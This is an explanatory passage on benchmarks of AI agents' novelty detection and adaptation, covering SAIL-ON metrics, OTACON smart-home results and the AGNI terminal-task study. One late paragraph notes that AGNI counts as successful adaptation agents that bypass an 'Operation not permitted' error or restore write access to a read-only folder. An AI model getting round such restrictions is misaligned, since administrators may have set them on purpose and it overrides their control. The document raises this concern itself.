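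| Agents | Other actors | The opponent uses a new opening |
| Actions | How other actors behave | The opponent takes longer over each move |
| Relations | Fixed relationships between things | Rooks and bishops swap starting squares |
| Interactions | Behaviour that affects several things | Capturing a piece also removes the capturing side's piece |
| Environment | Conditions that do not depend on any one thing | Every three turns, all pieces move forward one square |
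| Goals | What other actors are trying to do | To win, a player must capture one piece of each kind |
| Events | Series of changes that no actor directly causes | Captured pieces return after a delay |

These types describe what has changed in the world, whereas Boult and colleagues' formal types depend on who notices a change and how much loss it causes.

In each trial, the agent and an ordinary baseline agent start with familiar data. The evaluators then introduce a change at a moment unknown to the agent, and the change lasts until the end of the trial. They repeat the trial many times with the change at different points.

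Three measures cover detection: the share of trials that are *correctly detected*, meaning the alarm is raised only after the change; the share with a false alarm before the change; and the average delay in correctly detected trials. These measures need to be read together. If a trial lasts 200 days and the change comes on day 40, a detector that raises one alarm on a random day will be correct in about 80% of trials, but its average delay will be about 80 days.

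Two ratios measure recovery:

reaction performance = agent's performance after the change / baseline's performance before it

task improvement = agent's performance after the change / (agent's + baseline's performance after the change)

Suppose the change lowers the baseline's accuracy from 80% to 50%, while the agent averages 70% after it. The agent's reaction performance is 0.88 and its task improvement is 0.58. A task improvement of 0.5 would mean the agent matched the baseline. Reaction performance can exceed 1 without any adaptation if the agent was more accurate than the baseline before the change.

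Some agents kept performing well because their methods did not depend on the details that had changed. Holder and colleagues conclude that good performance after a change does not depend directly on detecting the change accurately. They also report that identifying the type of novelty did little to help agents adapt. This may be because a label such as "environment" is too broad to guide adaptation.

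### Tests that isolate one part of the problem

A poor result in a SAIL-ON trial can have several causes, and narrower tests help to separate them. *NovGrid* (Balloch, Lin and colleagues, 2022) isolates adaptation to a single changed rule or object in a simple grid world, which was later used to test WorldCloner. It distinguishes *barriers*, which lengthen the best solution, from *shortcuts*, which shorten it, and *deltas*, which leave its length unchanged.

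In NovGrid's example of a delta, a door starts to need a different key. After the change, an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent's score fell almost to that of a random agent. It recovered to 0.22 after one more attempt and levelled off at about 0.8 after about 300,000 steps. The original NovGrid does not measure detection.

*NovelCraft* (Feeney, Schneider and colleagues, 2022) tests detection on its own, in cluttered scenes. It records what an agent saw in Polycraft, the Minecraft-based world that Goel and colleagues used in their tests, sometimes with an unfamiliar object added. The added objects were often small, partly hidden or at the edge of the view, unlike the centred objects in most image collections.

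The best of five image detectors had an AUROC of 0.75. However, when the threshold was set so that 80% of alarms were correct, no detector caught more than 3% of the novel frames. Adding data on the positions and states of objects helped with changes that affected play. For whole episodes, AUROC rose from 0.82 with images alone to 0.85 with images and object data. NovelCraft's recordings are fixed, so they cannot show what an agent would do after an alarm.

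NovPhy, the test based on Angry Birds, isolates adaptation that requires physical reasoning. Its developers also tested people, and Holder and colleagues report that people still handled the novelties better than the AI agents did.

### Eight changes in a smart home

Evaluators have full control over games, but the changes they make to them are often artificial. *Detecting and Reacting to Smart Home Novelties* (Holder, Eaves and colleagues, 2025) applied the SAIL-ON method to data from four real homes, where sensors recorded motion, light, temperature and the opening of doors. The agent had to identify the resident's current activity from 11 possibilities, such as cooking, sleeping or taking medicine.

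Each trial covered 200 days, and the change came at a random point between days 30 and 50. The real recordings were too short for this, so the researchers extended them with synthetic days from a model trained on the real data. They ran 30 trials at each of three difficulty levels for every type of change.

| Type | Change in the home | Easy, medium and hard versions |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | Sensors that were off start working | 5, 10 or 30 sensors |
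| Agents | The resident's routine jumps ahead in time | 30–60, 120–150 or 260–300 days |
| Actions | Data come from another resident, who has a cognitive impairment | 25, 50 or 100% of the data |
| Relations | All the sensors in one room stop working | Study, living room or bedroom |
| Interactions | Visitors are in the home | 1, 2 or 3 visitors |
| Environment | A change in temperature makes motion sensors trigger at random | 5, 10 or 15% chance |
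| Goals | The resident pretends to go out, to satisfy a carer | 6, 12 or 18 times a day |
| Events | The day's activities speed up | 2, 5 or 10 times as fast |

(The paper's text gives different speeds for the last type, equivalent to about 1.1, 2 and 10 times.)

The levels describe how hard it should be to adapt to a change, not how hard it should be to detect it. A larger change is often easier to detect because it does more damage.

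### How OTACON works

The agent under test, OTACON, adds a detector to an ordinary activity classifier. Its developers learned what the changes were only after the evaluation. The system works in four steps:

1. Before deployment, it builds a probability model of the familiar sensor data. The model groups related measurements and similar moments, and it allows for groups it has not seen.
2. For each new observation *x*, it calculates the *surprisal*, −ln *p*(*x*). An observation with a probability of 0.1 has a surprisal of 2.3, and one with a probability of 0.001 has a surprisal of 6.9.
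3. A change-point detector looks for a lasting change in the surprisals and estimates when it began.
4. If performance has also suffered, OTACON replaces older training examples with ones from after that date and retrains the classifier at intervals.

Step 3 avoids part of the likelihood paradox, because OTACON can react to a fall in surprisal as well as a rise.

A detector based on surprisal can miss a change that doesn't affect the surprisals. Suppose a resident has always used two chairs equally often, so the model gives each a probability of 0.5. If the resident starts using only one of them, each observation has the same surprisal as before.

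Replacing the examples gradually also helped. When the developers retrained the classifier only on data from after the change, it performed poorly and adapted more slowly.

### What OTACON detected and recovered

The table averages the three difficulty levels. The baseline was a similar classifier that never retrained.

| Type | Correctly detected (%) | False alarm before change (%) | Delay (days) | Reaction performance, first 20 days | Reaction performance, all days after change | Task improvement |
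|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 17 | 0 | 103 | 1.03 | 1.04 | 0.51 |
| Agents | 94 | 3 | 13.5 | 0.82 | 0.94 | 0.53 |
| Actions | 90 | 2 | 6.5 | 0.79 | 1.18 | 0.59 |
| Relations | 17 | 1 | 95 | 1.04 | 1.05 | 0.51 |
| Interactions | 91 | 9 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.60 |
| Environment | 57 | 11 | 36.5 | 0.98 | 1.16 | 0.53 |
| Goals | 87 | 0 | 18.7 | 0.91 | 1.11 | 0.54 |
| Events | 22 | 0 | 48 | 1.03 | 1.06 | 0.52 |

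OTACON rarely detected sensors being switched on or off, and when it did, its alarms came no sooner than alarms at random times would have. But these changes hardly affected its accuracy, so it had little lost accuracy to recover. A caregiver might still want to know that every sensor in the bedroom had failed.

Visitors caused the most lasting drop in accuracy. OTACON usually detected them within a day and was then about one and a half times as accurate as the baseline, but it never fully regained its own earlier accuracy. After some other changes, it ended up more accurate than before. Holder and colleagues attribute this to extra sensor activity, which gave the classifier more chances to recognise activities.

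A larger drop in accuracy was sometimes followed by a faster recovery. Accuracy fell further with eighteen false departures a day than with six, but OTACON recovered sooner because it had more examples to learn from.

The researchers also tuned and tested two standard drift detectors. One, which monitored the classifier's errors, raised a false alarm before the change in 87% of trials. The other, which compared the distributions of individual measurements, did so in 51%, against 3% for OTACON. But the second detector correctly detected the randomly triggered motion sensors in 90% of trials, compared with OTACON's 57%, and did nearly as well with the new resident and the visitors.

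Even at a 3% false-alarm rate, roughly a quarter of homes would have a false alarm within a year, because the familiar part of a trial lasted only about 40 days.

Much of OTACON's advantage over the baseline came from retraining. A classifier that retrained every day, with no detector, recovered as well as OTACON or better on nearly every type of novelty. OTACON's detector did reduce the number of labels needed, because the agent received correct answers only after raising an alarm, and for at most half of its observations. In a real home, a person would have to supply those answers.

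### Breaking an assumption at a computer terminal

A SAIL-ON test designer can list the parts of a chessboard or a house and change each in turn. Choosing changes is harder when testing a language-model agent at a computer terminal, because the agent can solve the same task in many ways. An arbitrary change may not affect the agent, or may make the task impossible.

*When Successful Strategies Fail*, published in September 2026, introduces a method called AGNI (Assumption-Guided Novelty Injection) that starts from successful runs. GPT-5.5, a model from OpenAI, carries out most of the work:

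1. It attempts the original task eight times. AGNI drops the task if every attempt fails.
2. It examines the runs and lists things they relied on that the instructions did not promise, such as permission to write to a folder.
3. It designs a change that breaks one of these assumptions. The change may affect what the agent observes, which tools it can use, what it may do or how the computer responds.
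4. It builds the changed environment and writes an adapted solution. AGNI keeps the change only if the adapted solution passes the task's automatic tests and the original solution fails them.
5. It attempts the changed task eight times from scratch, and at least one attempt must succeed. AGNI rejects the task if any success did not involve adapting to the change, or if any attempt tried to cheat the tests.

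The agent receives the original instructions, which don't mention the change. In one task, it must count the log file lines that contain "ERROR", "WARNING" or "INFO". The changed files store the same text in a different encoding, which puts an extra zero byte after each letter, so an ordinary search finds nothing. In one run, GPT-5.5 got zeros, repeated the search and reported zeros. In another, the smaller GPT-5.4-mini got zeros, inspected the bytes, decoded the files and reported the correct counts of 4, 3 and 8.

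The researchers tested seven models, with five attempts at each task. Average success fell from 84.1% to 53.4% on the first set of 140 tasks. On two other sets, it fell from 63.6% to 37.6% and from 56.2% to 39.8%.

These figures do not estimate how much damage a typical software update would do. AGNI discards every change that leaves the original solution working, so the tests exclude most cases of tolerance. The researchers also selected the final tasks to cover a range of difficulty.

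### From recognising a change to revising the plan

To find out how much of the loss came from not knowing about the change, the researchers described the change in the instructions without explaining how to respond. If a model falls from 90% to 60% and reaches 80% with this description, it has recovered two thirds of the loss. On the first test set, models recovered an average of 71.7% of the loss, ranging from 59.2% to 82.1%, and the rest remained even though the agents knew what had changed.

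No one told the agents about the change, but they had often encountered evidence of it. The table gives results for the first test set. A retry means trying a failed approach again, or trying a version of it that relies on the same broken assumption. The last column gives the number of runs that ended right after a failed or incomplete step.

| Model | Success, original (%) | Success, changed (%) | Runs with a retry (%) | Runs that stopped too soon (%) |
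|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0 | 74.5 | 9.8 | 14 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5 | 61.9 | 15.2 | 20 |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7 | 74.7 | 18.1 | 11 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4 | 74.2 | 17.4 | 12 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6 | 29.4 | 27.8 | 21 |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9 | 35.5 | 40.7 | 16 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5 | 23.6 | 28.1 | 31 |

Agents that do better on the original tasks don't always adapt better. GPT-5.4-mini beat Kimi-2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash before the change but fell more than 12 points behind both after it.

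GPT-5.5 recognised that something was wrong in 80.6% of runs and Grok-4.20 in 80.0%. GPT-5.5 identified the cause in 78.5% of runs and revised its strategy in 77.5%, but Grok-4.20 identified the cause in only 55.3% and revised its strategy in 47.1%. For every model, revisions led to success more often when they followed a diagnosis. For Grok-4.20, the success rate was 64% with a diagnosis and 20% without one. This suggests that diagnosis helps when it identifies a specific cause, even though SAIL-ON's broad categories did little to help its agents.

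The comparison between the two models favours GPT-5.5 in several ways. GPT-5.5 had built the tasks, solved each at least once, and judged which stage every run had reached. A revision counted only if it overcame the obstacle, so the 47.1% excludes Grok-4.20's unsuccessful revisions. GPT-5.5 also ran with a high level of reasoning before each action, while Grok-4.20 ran with none.

More reasoning raised GPT-5.4-mini's success on changed tasks from 41.5% at the lowest setting to 61.9% at the highest. But Kimi-2.6 did better at a medium setting than at a high one, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash reached 74.2% with reasoning switched off. The reasoning setting alone therefore probably does not explain Grok-4.20's result.

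### Training on changed environments

The researchers then trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for completing terminal tasks. Each training set contained 8,000 tasks. The table gives success rates on the first test set, whose tasks did not appear in training.

| Training tasks | Success, original (%) | Success, changed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 36.3 | 7.1 |
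| 8,000 ordinary tasks | 56.9 | 11.1 |
| 4,000 ordinary tasks, and changed versions of 4,000 others | 56.2 | 27.6 |
| 4,000 ordinary tasks, and changed versions of the same ones | 59.8 | 29.5 |
| The same pairs, with a label for each action | 64.3 | 37.9 |

Training on ordinary tasks made the model more capable but widened the gap between its performance on original and changed tasks. Replacing half of the training tasks with changed versions more than doubled success on changed tasks and barely reduced performance on ordinary ones. In the last row, the model also had to label each command as executing, inspecting, diagnosing, revising or verifying.

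Rewarding particular steps was less successful. When one scheme gave credit for trying new fixes after a failure and a diagnosis, the share of failed commands rose from 17% to 41%, and success on changed tasks dropped to 25.1%.

The gain carried over only weakly to the second test set, where success on changed tasks rose from 2.7% with ordinary training to 5.0% with training on pairs. AGNI generated the changes for both training and testing, so the results may reflect practice with one generator's kinds of change, as with the randomised scenes used to train robot arms.

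These tests can also reward behaviour that would be wrong elsewhere. In one changed environment, a command for starting a server fails with the message "Operation not permitted", and the successful agent starts the server another way. The researchers also count restoring write access to a read-only folder as adaptation. On a company's computer, an administrator may have set such restrictions on purpose. *When Successful Strategies Fail* acknowledges that an agent may take harmful actions or break constraints while completing a task, which its success rates do not measure.

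### Whether a designed novelty can stand for an unforeseen one

Holder, Langley and colleagues concede that true open-world tasks are those that nobody has yet considered, even in simulation. Someone foresaw every change in these tests, and the firewall in SAIL-ON only ensured that this person was not the agent's designer.

That is enough for some purposes. A hidden change that defeats an agent reveals a real weakness, no matter who thought of the change. If the agent recovers, its designers cannot have written a special rule for that change. AGNI's results also suggest that such tests measure something stable, because the same four models did best on changed tasks in all three sets.

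Success rates are harder to carry over to deployment, because they depend on how often each kind of change occurs. OTACON correctly detected 91% of changes involving visitors and 17% of those in which a room's sensors failed. If nine in ten real changes were visitors and the rest were failed sensors, it would detect about 84% of them, but only about 24% if the proportions were reversed. SAIL-ON's eight types ensure variety, but nothing suggests that they are equally common in a home or on a street.

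GPT-5.5 rated 72% of AGNI's 345 test changes at least four out of five for how plausible they would be in practice. Such realism helps only in part, because a change that a language model rates as plausible is, almost by definition, one that people have already described.

The tests also simplify how changes occur. Both the smart-home study and AGNI introduce one change at a time, and AGNI's agents have at most 32 turns to respond. In deployment, a delivery robot could encounter a new gate during a storm, after weeks without anything unusual happening.

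Holder, Langley and colleagues note that hiding the changes makes results harder for other scientists to verify. Publishing the changes solves that problem but lets the next team of designers prepare for them.

A delivery company could make its test changes more like unforeseen ones by having outsiders choose them and by keeping whole types of change out of development. Engineers could also train an agent only on data from before a past surprise, such as the appearance of a new kind of gate, and then replay the event. Few companies will have records of many such events, and each stops being a fair test once engineers have used it to improve the agent.
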